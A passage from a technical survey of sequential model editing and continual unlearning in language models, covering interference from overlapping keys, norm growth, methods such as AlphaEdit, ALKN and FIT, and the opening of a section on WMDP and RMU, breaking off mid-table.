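The gradual loss remained after the correction. The neighbourhood score was 80.6% when the corrected ROME made each of the 5,000 edits on a fresh copy of GPT-J, but 59.5% when it made them all in sequence on one copy. General abilities also still declined over long sequences of edits.

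### Overlapping facts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, attribute this loss to superposition, which here means storing more facts than there are dimensions. They apply ROME's formula repeatedly. After n edits, the matrix is

W_n = W₀ + Σᵢ δᵢ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ), with δᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ.

Multiplying by kⱼ, the key of a fact that nobody has edited, gives the original output W₀kⱼ plus an interference term:

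Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ)δᵢ, where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ).

Each edit therefore shifts the unedited fact's output in the direction of δᵢ, the correction meant for the edited fact. The output doesn't move if the overlap p is 0, and it moves as far as the edited fact's own output if p is 1. Added together, these shifts give the same sum that Wu and colleagues used for image models, in different notation.

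Because p includes C⁻¹, the overlap depends on the angles between keys after whitening, which rescales the stored keys so that they spread equally in every direction. For example, the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate. If these are the only stored keys, whitening shrinks the first direction tenfold relative to the second. The keys then point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so p is 0, and the second coordinate, where they differ, is enough to distinguish them in an edit.

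Hu and colleagues computed the overlap p for all pairs of 128 facts in 11 models. The overlaps averaged about zero and most were tiny, but a few were very large. This tail of large overlaps was shorter in larger models. In the first layer, the twentieth-largest of the 16,256 overlaps was 0.61 in GPT2-Small, 0.53 in GPT2-Medium, 0.35 in GPT2-Large and 0.07 in GPT-J.

To compare a wider range of models, Hu and colleagues use the kurtosis of the overlaps, which is high when most values cluster near the mean and a few lie far away. Kurtosis rose with model size within each family. But it would stay the same if every overlap doubled, so the rise is only indirect evidence that overlaps shrink.

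The largest overlaps may come from shared final tokens rather than related knowledge. In GPT-J's first layer, p is 1.00 for "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky", and for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". The feed-forward part of that layer receives only the current token, so two subjects that end in the same token have the same key. Later layers, which editing methods usually change, also receive information about the preceding words and can separate such names.

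### Does interference grow linearly?

Hu and colleagues state that interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends to infinity. Their formula doesn't imply this, because overlaps that average to zero partly cancel.

As with the shifts in image models, the sum of random contributions typically grows only with the square root of the number of edits. It grows linearly only if the products p(kᵢ, kⱼ)δᵢ have a nonzero average for the unedited fact, which could happen if the edits concentrate on one subject area and make similar changes. If the overlaps have a long tail, some facts may fail suddenly while most barely change, because a single edit with an overlap of 1 shifts a fact as far as 400 equally large edits with random overlaps of ±0.05 typically do.

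Hu and colleagues ran only one direct test, a sequence of ROME edits to GPT-J. The model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them. This shows that damage accumulates, but it doesn't show how fast the interference term grows.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, added up all the updates to one layer of LLaMA-2 7B and calculated the largest singular value of the sum. This value is the most that the combined update can change the layer's output for a key of length 1. MEND, the third method in the table, uses a trained network to generate each weight change.

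| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 75.5 |
| 100 | 15.6 | 23.4 | 127.9 |
| 200 | 57.6 | 935 | 191.0 |

When the number of edits rose tenfold, from 10 to 100, the figure grew about ninefold with MEND, which is nearly linear. It grew 3.1-fold with MEMIT, close to the square root of ten, and only 2.2-fold with ROME.

The pattern changed with the second hundred MEMIT edits, which together contributed at least 39 times as much as the first hundred. Neither linear nor square-root growth describes that jump. It most likely happened because the edits themselves had grown, since each δᵢ depends on weights that earlier edits have changed. These figures measure the worst possible direction, though, so the output for an ordinary fact may move much less.

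### Condition numbers and growing weights

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of general ability to the matrix's condition number, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Their theorem sets an upper limit on how far a key would have to move for the edited matrix to return the original value. The limit rises with the condition number, and both grew as edits accumulated because the largest singular value rose while the smallest hardly changed. Like the bound on drift in image models, the limit shows how bad the harm could get but doesn't predict the actual harm.

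Ma and colleagues' remedy, PRUNE, reduces only those singular values of the summed update that exceed the largest one in the original matrix. After 100 MEMIT edits, LLaMA-2 scored close to zero on four general tasks, but with PRUNE its scores stayed close to the unedited model's. They applied PRUNE just once, after the last edit, so the original abilities must still have been present in the weights, overwhelmed by a few oversized changes. But PRUNE also reduces the total drift, so its success doesn't show that the condition number is the cause.

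The larger models degraded more in these tests. After 300 MEMIT edits, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) had hardly changed, while LLaMA-2 (7 billion) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion) scored close to zero. If smaller overlaps protected larger models, those models should have degraded less. But the models come from different families, and Hu and colleagues found signs of more overlap in Llama 2 than in other models of similar size.

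Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, identify two further problems, one of which is overfitting. An unedited Llama3-8B assigns an average probability of 49% to facts it recalls correctly. After an edit, the new answer had a probability of 77% with MEMIT and 99% with EMMET, a version of ROME that edits facts in batches. Gradient descent had kept raising the new answer's probability long after it became the most likely one.

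The other problem is that the weights grow. After 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B, the norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) had doubled with AlphaEdit and risen more than tenfold with MEMIT.

Every layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so a layer with larger outputs has more influence. Before the edits, the feed-forward part of layer 8 accounted for about 1% of the combined length of all the outputs. Its share rose to 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, and the five layers MEMIT edited together accounted for 85%. The edited model produced the new facts, but its other layers had little influence left.

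*Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that GPT2-XL's layer outputs became smaller after ROME edits even as the edited matrix grew, so larger outputs can't explain every decline.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues tested their explanation with ENCORE, a modified editing procedure that stops gradient descent once the new answer is the most likely one and penalises the squared distance from the original weights. With ENCORE, Llama3-8B kept its average score on six general tasks through 10,000 edits, and 89% of the edits still worked, against 50% with plain MEMIT. The penalty was the more important change for preserving general ability in Llama2-7B, while Llama3-8B needed both changes. ENCORE inserted the 10,000 facts in batches of 100, so it changed the weights only 100 times.

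### AlphaEdit and its limits

Like *SPEED* in image models, AlphaEdit uses a projection P to confine each edit to directions that the protected knowledge hardly uses. Here these are the directions in which the sampled Wikipedia keys give K₀K₀ᵀ eigenvalues below 0.01. The edit is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where R = V₁ − WK₁ and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The K_p term discourages changes to earlier edits, and I keeps the update small.

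Fang and colleagues tested their projection method by making 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B. The edited model produced 98.9% of the new facts, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. Its neighbourhood score was 67.9%, higher than MEMIT's 51.6% but lower than the unedited model's 89.5%. The projection protects the sampled keys, which may not include those for CounterFact's neighbouring facts.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's success rate and extended the test to 10,000 edits. Performance held until about 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Llama3-8B's score on the MMLU exam fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and the model became worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones.

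After 5,000 edits, the share of new facts in place was close to 50% on all four models tested, no better than chance. After 10,000, it was back up to 98% on GPT-J, but Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the model had recovered or the evaluation was faulty. The method also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2 within 2,000 edits, which they tentatively attribute to differences in how those models are built.

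Two other papers suggest why the protection weakens. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that a finite sample of keys gives only an approximate projection, so every edit slightly alters the knowledge it should preserve. According to *EvoEdit* (2025), the term that protects earlier edits keeps growing and leaves less freedom for new ones. This second problem resembles running out of room, but it depends on the method of protection as well as the number of earlier edits.

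### The same 10,000 facts in one batch

The damage seems to come from inserting facts one at a time, rather than from crowding among the facts themselves. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sequential and batch insertion on an instruction-tuned Llama3-8B. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 sequential edits. Inserting all 10,000 facts in one batch left the edits effective and preserved the model's ability to classify sentiment.

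Liu and colleagues then derived a sequential rule that reaches the same weights as the batch. If old and new knowledge have equal weight in the least-squares problem, the rule simplifies to

Wⱼ = Wⱼ₋₁ + (vⱼ − Wⱼ₋₁kⱼ)kⱼᵀAⱼ⁻¹,

where Aⱼ is K₀K₀ᵀ plus kᵢkᵢᵀ for every edit so far. The running sum takes all earlier keys into account, and each edit corrects only the remaining gap. The keys and desired outputs have to stay fixed, which the developer can ensure by calculating them with a saved copy of the original model. Otherwise, damage from earlier edits would affect later targets.

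The paper also derives an upper bound on how much the weights' norm can grow. If an editor ignores past keys, every edit can add about the same amount, so the bound rises linearly with the number of edits. If it includes past keys, Aⱼ grows and the t-th edit can add only about 1/t as much, so after t edits the bound has grown like 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, or roughly log t. With the batch-equivalent rule, the bound doesn't rise as edits accumulate.

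These results assume that keys and corrections stay within fixed limits, which may no longer hold as a model approaches collapse. In the experiments, though, the norms for the three kinds of editor grew in the predicted order. With a version of MEMIT that included past keys, the norm rose sharply after about 6,000 edits, just as sentiment accuracy fell.

With the batch-equivalent rule, Qwen3-8B scored 72.5% on MMLU after 1,000 single edits and 70.5% after 10,000. The share of successful edits fell from 98.8% to 91.3%. On CounterFact's neighbouring facts, the model gave the original answer 11.3% of the time after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. Without a score for the unedited model, we can't tell how much of this is damage from editing, but a steady MMLU score doesn't guarantee that neighbouring facts remain intact.

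This is the strongest evidence against Hu and colleagues' claim that superposition is the fundamental reason for failure. The model still works after the batch edit, even though the batch contains the same facts with the same initial overlaps. Overlap creates the interference, but solving for all the edits together keeps it from growing out of control. The rule matches the batch exactly only if edits to one layer don't change the keys of another. In MEMIT, they usually do change them, although Liu and colleagues report that the rule still works well there.

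### The longest sequences so far

Other recent methods also preserve general ability through thousands of edits. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) introduces GEdit. Over 10,000 edits with GEdit, a Llama model's MMLU score fell from 62% to 58%, while the competing methods lowered it to 10% within the first few thousand.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) rescales each new value vector to a length typical of the original model but keeps its direction. This delayed degradation more than fourfold on average. The paper reports inserting all 20,877 facts in its CounterFact sequence one at a time without clear degradation. Changing only the length of the edits would be unlikely to help this much if the model had run out of directions.

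*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies methods that continually normalise their updates using statistics from earlier edits. In sequences of 20,000 edits, removing the normalisation caused immediate collapse. With normalisation, successive updates became nearly perpendicular and their size stayed bounded, which limits interference and drift. *UltraEdit* (2025), which introduces one of these methods, reports making 2 million edits but does not evaluate the edited model's broader performance at that scale.

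Another option is to make the edits outside the model's main weights. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits a separate memory of short word sequences. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

More demanding edits still damage a model's other abilities much sooner. *ManiEdit* (2026) inserts free text instead of short facts into Qwen2.5-7B. Two older methods, AnyEdit and RECT, lowered the model's MMLU score from 70.4% to below 10% within 100 edits. The paper's new method left it at 64.9% after 500 edits.

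Making several edits about the same subject is also difficult, because their keys are nearly identical. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested such edits on Llama-3.1-8B and found that its own method's overall editing score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. This score measures whether the edits work, not general ability, but the drop shows that similarity between edits can still limit a method designed to handle it.

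### What carries over to erasure

A closed-form erasure is a fact edit whose new value is the anchor's output, so much of the mathematics applies directly. The rule by Liu and colleagues should be easier to use in Stable Diffusion than in a language model, because the text encoder stays fixed and the embeddings that serve as keys don't change between edits. If a developer kept the running sum and took the anchors' outputs from the original weights, the result after each request would be exactly the same as erasing all the concepts requested so far at once.

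That would remove the extra damage from making the edits one after another, but not the damage that a simultaneous edit itself causes. UCE, for instance, ruined Stable Diffusion v1.4 when it erased 100 celebrities at once. Liu and colleagues tested the rule only on facts.

Language models also give editing methods more dimensions to work with. In Llama3-8B, the keys to the edited matrices have 14,336 dimensions, compared with 768 for the text embeddings of Stable Diffusion v1.4, so even ten thousand facts could in principle have linearly independent keys.

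The biggest difference from concept erasure is that fact edits insert many different answers, so the corrections δᵢ point in many directions and partly cancel. Erasures often map every target to the same anchor, which gives the corrections a common direction, as in the celebrity sequence.

Ma and colleagues describe an extreme case where N edits all change the answer to one question to "Biden". Adding the same update N times multiplies its largest singular value by N. This wouldn't happen in a real sequence of ROME edits, because the first edit would leave nothing for the second to correct. But when a developer redirects 100 different celebrities to "person", the model's output for each celebrity initially differs from the target, so each edit makes a change. Success with 10,000 varied facts therefore doesn't show that a model could withstand 10,000 erasures with one shared replacement.

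Fact edits are harsher in another respect. A CounterFact edit forces the model to give an answer it had assigned low probability, sometimes with near certainty, whereas an anchor is something the model already produces. Fact edits are also narrow, since each targets a single subject's key. A hazardous topic has no such key, so erasing it means changing the model's response to many subjects and questions at once.

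## Long streams of deletion requests in language models

Deletion requests to language models usually cover whole texts, such as personal profiles, news articles or books, rather than single facts. Developers therefore tend to remove these texts by training the model further, for instance with gradient ascent or negative preference optimization (NPO), instead of computing a weight change directly. Some methods ruin a model within five requests, while others leave its exam scores almost unchanged after 300.

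### Four batches of news and ten books

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, ran an early test of successive deletions. They trained Llama 2 7B on BBC news articles, then used gradient ascent and NPO, with and without a retain term, to delete 3.3 million tokens of those articles from the model in four batches of about 0.8 million each. The model's scores on questions about articles it should have kept tended to fall with each batch.

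Both the length of the sequence and the amount of text deleted contributed to the decline. When the team deleted articles in a single operation, scores fell as the amount of text grew and were lowest at the full 3.3 million tokens. Without a retain term, both gradient ascent and NPO reduced the score from 55.2 to zero after deleting the first 0.8 million tokens. Later deletions could therefore lower the score further only in the versions with a retain term, which scored between 27.3 and 45.4 after one deletion.

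Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, give scores for every step of a longer sequence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B briefly on ten books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and then removed the books one at a time. Besides gradient ascent and NPO, they tested three other methods:

- Gradient difference adds terms to gradient ascent that train the model on mismatched continuations and hold its predictions on other books in place.
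- The task vector method trains the model further on the book, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights.
- SSU, their own method, uses a task vector but changes only the weights with the largest gradients for the book.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU. The unedited model scored 66.2.

| Method | 1 book | 4 books | 5 books | 8 books | 10 books |
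|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 58.2 | 48.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Task vector | 66.2 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 66.0 | 65.4 | 62.0 | 57.8 | 54.8 |
| Gradient difference | 65.4 | 65.8 | 64.0 | 61.1 | 60.8 |
| SSU | 66.3 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 62.6 | 60.2 |

The worst damage from gradient difference showed up on MT-Bench, which rates a model's conversation out of ten, rather than on the exam. The model's score fell from 8.0 to 4.9 between the fourth and fifth books. With gradient ascent, the model ended up doing worse than guessing on the exam but still scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, down from 8.2 before any deletion.

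Deleting the fifth book, *Pride and Prejudice*, with gradient ascent lowered the model's MMLU score by 17.5 points, compared with 1 to 8 points for each earlier book. The larger drop may reflect a threshold in the number of deletions or something about the book itself. Dou and colleagues tested only one order, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

The team also cut the learning rate tenfold after the fifth book, which may be why the curves flatten from there. Some models still collapsed at the lower rate. The task vector method's score fell from 35.2 to zero at the ninth book. On Mistral 7B, where the team made the same cut after three books, gradient ascent fell from 60.5 to zero at the fourth. Guessing would score above zero, so these models had presumably stopped producing usable answers.

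The deletions achieved little. Even before them, the model's continuations of *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* scored 15.3 out of 100 for overlap with the real text, only slightly more than the 13.8 for books it had not been trained on for the test. Gradient ascent lowered the Sherlock Holmes score to 14.3 and reduced the model's MMLU score by eight points.

### How earlier deletions weaken later material

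Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, distinguish two ways that repeated deletions damage a model's other abilities. Accumulative decline is the damage that builds up with each deletion. Cascading degradation occurs because deleting one text also partly erases similar texts that are due for deletion later. If the developer then trains just as hard to delete those weakened texts, the model over-erases them and loses other abilities.

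The team tested this on TOFU's invented biographies, using NPO with a retain term to delete five groups of four authors one after another. Before they deleted a group, the probability the model assigned to the answers about those authors had already dropped substantially.

For comparison, each group was also deleted independently from a fresh copy of the model, to the same depth of forgetting as in the continual run. Continual deletion reduced utility more per group, and the loss per group grew along the sequence, so the total damage grew faster than the number of deletions.

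Wuerkaixi and colleagues also compared continual deletion with joint deletion of all the groups, and present the result as further evidence of the cascade. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, report a similar contrast for gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B. A single-shot deletion had little effect, while 25 sequential requests made performance on retained texts decline rapidly. This may be partly because the repeated runs involved more training in total. Joint deletion can also cause damage, as the larger batches in *MUSE* showed.

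Logistic regression, a simple classifier, shows why it is dangerous to run gradient ascent on material that earlier deletions have already weakened. Gradient ascent pushes on each example with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. If an earlier deletion lowers p from 0.9 to 0.5, 1 − p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the next push is five times as strong even though less remains to erase.

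Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a general version for two related datasets with matching labels. If gradient ascent runs for T steps on the second dataset, the weight changes satisfy

‖Δθ after the first deletion‖ > ‖Δθ from a fresh copy‖ + T · C · √n,

where n is the number of examples, C is a positive constant that depends on the data, and the norm weights each direction by how much the data use it. The extra movement grows with T, so a fixed training schedule makes the problem worse.

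NPO shrinks the gradient on texts whose probability has already fallen, but only if its reference π_ref is still the original model. With β = 1, a drop from 0.9 to 0.5 then gives the text's gradient a weight of 0.71. If the developer resets the reference to the current model at each request, the weight starts at 1 again.

The method that Wuerkaixi and colleagues propose, ALKN, builds on task vectors and adjusts them in three ways. First, it multiplies each token's training loss by

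ỹ = σ(s(π − 1)),

where π is the probability that the current model gives to the token, s is a positive constant and σ is the logistic function. With s = 5, a well-remembered token at π = 0.9 gets a factor of 0.38, and a half-forgotten one at 0.2 gets 0.02. Second, ALKN steers each request towards weights that earlier requests have not changed much. Third, it lowers the learning rate for weights that they have changed.

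The table gives the utility of a small model, Phi-1.5, as the five groups were deleted. It was 0.524 before any deletion.

| Method | 1 group | 2 groups | 3 groups | 4 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.477 | 0.443 | 0.349 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.482 | 0.447 | 0.381 | 0.309 | 0.184 |
| ALKN | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.458 | 0.453 |

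With NPO, the loss per group rose from 0.041 for the first group to 0.125 for the fifth. With ALKN, the combined loss from the last two groups was less than 0.01. Both methods erased the biographies to a similar depth, leaving an overlap with the true answers between 0.32 and 0.39 after each deletion. Since the texts and the depth of erasure were nearly the same, the acceleration with NPO must come from the procedure.

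Removing the factor ỹ from ALKN reduced the fifth group's overlap to 0.23, well below what the team considered sufficient, and utility to 0.335. These results support the cascade account.

Similarity between the texts still affects how much other knowledge the model loses. When Wuerkaixi and colleagues deleted three Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B one after another, the model's score on a broad test of its earlier knowledge fell from 0.764 to 0.562 with ALKN and to zero with NPO plus a retain term.

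### Switching the deletion on only when needed

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, leave the original weights frozen. Their method, O³, puts all the deletions into one small LoRA adapter with matrices A and B. For request t, training includes the penalty

‖(A_{t−1})ᵀA_t‖²,

which is zero if the new columns of A are perpendicular to the previous ones. The penalty compares each version of A only with the one before it, so nothing in the formula stops the third request from reusing the directions of the first.

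A separate detector estimates how closely a prompt resembles the deleted texts and sets the adapter's strength accordingly. For an unrelated prompt, the adapter should stay off, and the model then answers exactly as it did before any deletion. O³ needs no retain set. Because the base model's weights are frozen, O³ can lose ability on a retained topic only if the detector switches the adapter on by mistake, but the deleted material also remains in those weights.

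### Three hundred requests

Xu and colleagues tested longer sequences. They used GPT-4o to write 600 invented texts: 200 personal profiles, 200 research papers and pieces of code standing in for copyrighted work, and 200 harmful texts. The harmful texts contained things like rumours and conspiracy theories, not the hazardous subjects that some developers try to remove. The team trained five models, with 6 to 14 billion parameters, on all 600 texts and then deleted 300 of the texts from the models one at a time. They also trained a reference model on only the other 300.

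A large number of requests can involve little text. Many of these texts are under 100 tokens long, so all 300 deletions together probably removed far less text than a single batch in *MUSE*.

To measure retention, the team combines three scores on the retained texts: the probability of the right answer, its overlap with the model's answer, and the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. If R is their geometric mean and R_ref is the reference model's figure, then

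retain utility = max(0, 1 − |R/R_ref − 1|).

Forget degree is the same formula applied to the deleted texts. A score of 1 means the edited model behaves like the reference. Both scores penalise deviations in either direction, so a model that produces only gibberish gets zero for both forgetting and retention.

The team's own method, FIT, first filters each request by splitting the text into chunks and comparing their embeddings with those of everything already deleted. It skips a chunk that resembles earlier material unless leaving it out would noticeably change the model's loss on the request. This exception is meant for text such as "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob", which look alike but contain different private information.

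The filter is meant to protect common words, which otherwise lose a little probability with every deletion. If each request cut the odds of a shared word by 2%, 300 requests would leave it with 0.2% of its original odds.

Next, FIT chooses how aggressively to delete. It measures the length of the gradient g of the loss with respect to the text's embedding z. When g is short, it trains the model on random labels, an aggressive method. For a medium length it uses NPO, and for a long g it uses NPO with a term that holds predictions on retained texts in place. The justification is the bound

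|L(z + δ) − L(z)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖δ‖ + (β/2) · ‖δ‖²,

where L is the loss, δ is a small change to the embedding and β limits how quickly the gradient can change. The bound describes changes to the text's embedding, whereas deletion changes the model's weights, so it supports the rule only loosely.

Finally, FIT switches off each layer in turn, measures how much the loss on the deletion request changes, and updates only the quarter of layers with the largest change (8 of 32 in Llama 3 8B). This is meant to limit parameter drift, the suspected cause of damage in long erasure sequences on image models.

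The table shows Llama 3 8B after all 300 requests. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems.

| Method | Forget degree | Retain utility | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.55 | 0.48 | 62.2 | 47.1 |
| NPO | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
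| ALKN | 0.60 | 0.62 | 62.2 | 57.1 |
| O³ | 0.64 | 0.63 | – | – |
| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6 | 57.0 |

Gradient ascent reduced the model's MMLU accuracy to chance, and its retain utility was already zero at the first checkpoint, after 60 requests. With NPO, the model lost nearly everything it had learned from the retained texts but kept most of its general knowledge. Similarly, some image models lose the ability to draw celebrities who weren't erased but can still draw everyday scenes.

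MMLU scores after NPO varied widely between models. The instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model scored 23.1% and Yi-6B scored 24.4%, both no better than guessing. Qwen3-14B scored 72.1%, compared with 80.0% for its reference. With FIT, all five models finished within one point of their references.

FIT preserved less of the narrower knowledge. On Llama 3 8B, its retain utility was 0.88 after 60 requests, 0.71 after 120 and still 0.71 after 300. On Llama 2 7B, it never fell below 0.94. The damage to Llama 3 seems to level off after 120 requests, but the intermediate figures are approximate because Xu and colleagues interpolated the reference scores between checkpoints. The set of retained texts also shrank from 540 to 300 as the requests accumulated.

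O³'s retention fell more steadily, from 0.90 to 0.63. Since its base model is frozen, either the detector must have misclassified more and more retained texts as deleted, or the adapter must have done more harm whenever it was on.

The team also removed FIT's parts one at a time. Without the choice of method, retain utility on Llama 3 8B fell to 0.07 and GSM8K to 14.1%. Retain utility was 0.48 without the choice of layers and 0.63 without the filter. The 0.07 probably exaggerates the value of switching methods, because NPO with a retain term, used alone for every request, reached 0.60. The fixed method in the ablation was presumably more aggressive. MMLU stayed between 62% and 64% in all three tests, so it barely reflected the damage that was obvious in GSM8K and retain utility.

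### A model that improved as deletions accumulated

Gradient ascent with retain training produced a strange pattern on Llama 3 8B. Retain utility was only 0.01 after 60 requests, then rose to 0.08, 0.14, 0.44 and finally 0.48. Forget degree rose at the same time. Xu and colleagues do not explain the recovery.

Each request pushed the model away from one short text but also trained it further on the retained ones. The first requests may have damaged the model more than the extra training could repair, while later rounds may have repaired more than they damaged. Forget degree would rise too, because a model that has regained its fluency behaves more like the reference on the deleted texts than one that produces gibberish.

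Retain utility was unstable as deletion requests accumulated. On the instruction-tuned Llama, it rose to 0.43 after 180 requests and fell back to 0.06 after 240. On Qwen3-14B, it started at 0.85 and ended at 0.44. The damage in these runs clearly didn't grow by a fixed amount with each deletion, since utility sometimes improved greatly after further deletions.

### When later deletions stop working

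A model can also keep its abilities but lose the capacity to forget. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in image classifiers in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*. They tested five methods, deleting either 1% of the training images or one whole class at a time.

Later deletions removed less than earlier ones, and some images that the classifier could no longer recognise became recognisable again without further training on them. When the team deleted random images, accuracy on the last batch was on average about 33% higher than on a batch deleted from a fresh model.

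Deleted material can also return in language models. Dou and colleagues found that, with every method they tested, the overlap between the model's output and some previously removed books rose again as they deleted others.

Shi and colleagues explain the failures with a linear model trained on squared error. Each deletion changes the weights according to

θ_t = A_t θ_{t−1} − c_t, with A_t = I + F_t − λR_t.

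F_t measures how strongly the deleted data use each direction and R_t does the same for the retained data, both scaled by the step size. λ is the weight on retention, and c_t depends on the labels. Suppose that in some shared set of directions F_t exceeds λR_t by at least ρ at every step. Repeated multiplication by A_t then stretches any component in those directions by at least

(1 + ρ)ⁿ

after n deletions. With ρ = 0.02, that is a factor of 7 after 100 deletions and 380 after 300.

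Shi and colleagues argue that, for the weights to stay bounded, training must either avoid the shared directions, which weakens new deletions, or cancel earlier movement, which brings back old material. Their definition of plasticity collapse assumes that the model stays useful throughout. Without that assumption, the weights could also grow until the model breaks, which may be closer to what happens to language models under plain gradient ascent. This growth isn't inevitable, because A_t shrinks the components along the shared directions if retained data use those directions strongly enough or if λ is large enough.

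The measurements fit the account but do not prove it. Weight updates became smaller along the sequence, and in the runs where forgetting got worse, the share of each update that lay in the main shared direction fell. But the team calculated that direction from the updates themselves. Large early updates influence it most, so later ones would tend to fit it less well whatever the cause.

Plasticity collapse seems to contradict cascading degradation, in which later texts become too easy to erase. Training on retained images may explain the difference. If some of those images are due for deletion later, each round also strengthens the model's memory of them.

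### A setting in which errors do not build up

In simpler models, each deletion has an exact target: the parameters that the developer would get by retraining on the remaining data. A second-order method tries to reach them with a single step,

θ_new = θ + H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ),

where ℓ is the loss on the deleted example and H is the curvature of the total loss on everything that remains. Like gradient ascent, this raises the loss on the deleted example. But H⁻¹ shortens the step in directions that matter to the remaining data, and the step has a definite length, so there is no question of when to stop.

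If the loss is quadratic and the model starts at its optimum, the deletion step lands exactly on the retrained solution. The next deletion also starts from an optimum, so no error builds up as long as the remaining data still determine a single best solution. A long sequence of deletions therefore doesn't by itself make errors grow uncontrollably.

With other losses, each deletion generally leaves a small error. The next deletion starts from a slightly wrong model, so errors can build up.

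The exact result does not apply to language models, because they have no single best set of weights and gradient ascent is not designed to find the weights that retraining would produce.

### Is the lost ability destroyed or suppressed?

A model that scores zero may have lost the knowledge behind its answers, or it may still have the knowledge but be unable to express it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a separate 2026 paper by Xu, Yue and colleagues, distinguishes reversible loss, in which the model's outputs collapse but its internal features remain largely intact, from irreversible loss, in which the internal representations are also damaged. Output scores can look the same in both cases.

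A reversible loss of the deleted material means that the deletion has failed, while a reversible loss of other abilities means that the model can be in better condition than its scores suggest.

Several results suggest that the model's other abilities are suppressed rather than destroyed. In the fact-editing experiments, Ma and colleagues restored most of a collapsed model's general ability just by shrinking a few oversized changes to its weights. The recovery of Llama 3 8B under gradient ascent with retain training is weaker evidence, because the model was being trained on the same texts used to test it and may have learned them again from scratch.

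Plain gradient ascent may do more lasting harm. When the FIT team tested whether models would recover deleted texts, the forget degree of those treated with gradient ascent stayed near zero. This score could mean either that the models remained broken or that they had fully recovered the texts.

If an ability is easy to restore, the deletions cannot have used up the space it needs, which counts against the geometric explanation. Irreversible loss would not prove that explanation, because training that moves the weights far enough can overwrite an ability even in a model with plenty of spare room.

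## Removing hazardous topics from language models

Some developers want to remove whole topics from a language model, such as those that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Much of the knowledge in these topics is also used in medicine, research and computer security, so erasing it can easily damage the model's knowledge of legitimate subjects.

### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

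*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover knowledge close to dangerous knowledge, and experts removed anything sensitive. Guessing scores about 25%, as on MMLU.

Li and colleagues published their erasure method in two versions, first as CUT and later as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). Both work on the activations in one layer, the vectors that the layer passes on to the rest of the model. Training minimises

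E‖M(x_f) − v‖² + α · E‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖².

M gives the edited model's activations, and M₀ gives the original model's. x_f is a text on the hazardous topic, x_r is a text from the retain set, and α weights the retention term. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous texts towards a vector v, and the second keeps the activations for retain-set texts close to the original model's. In CUT, v is the original activation shifted along a direction from "expert" to "novice", which the team found by comparing prompts such as "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a subject. In RMU, v is a random vector.

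The team erased the biology and cybersecurity topics together by alternating between them during training. They did not erase chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after CUT on two models. The last four rows are for individual MMLU subjects.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
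|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
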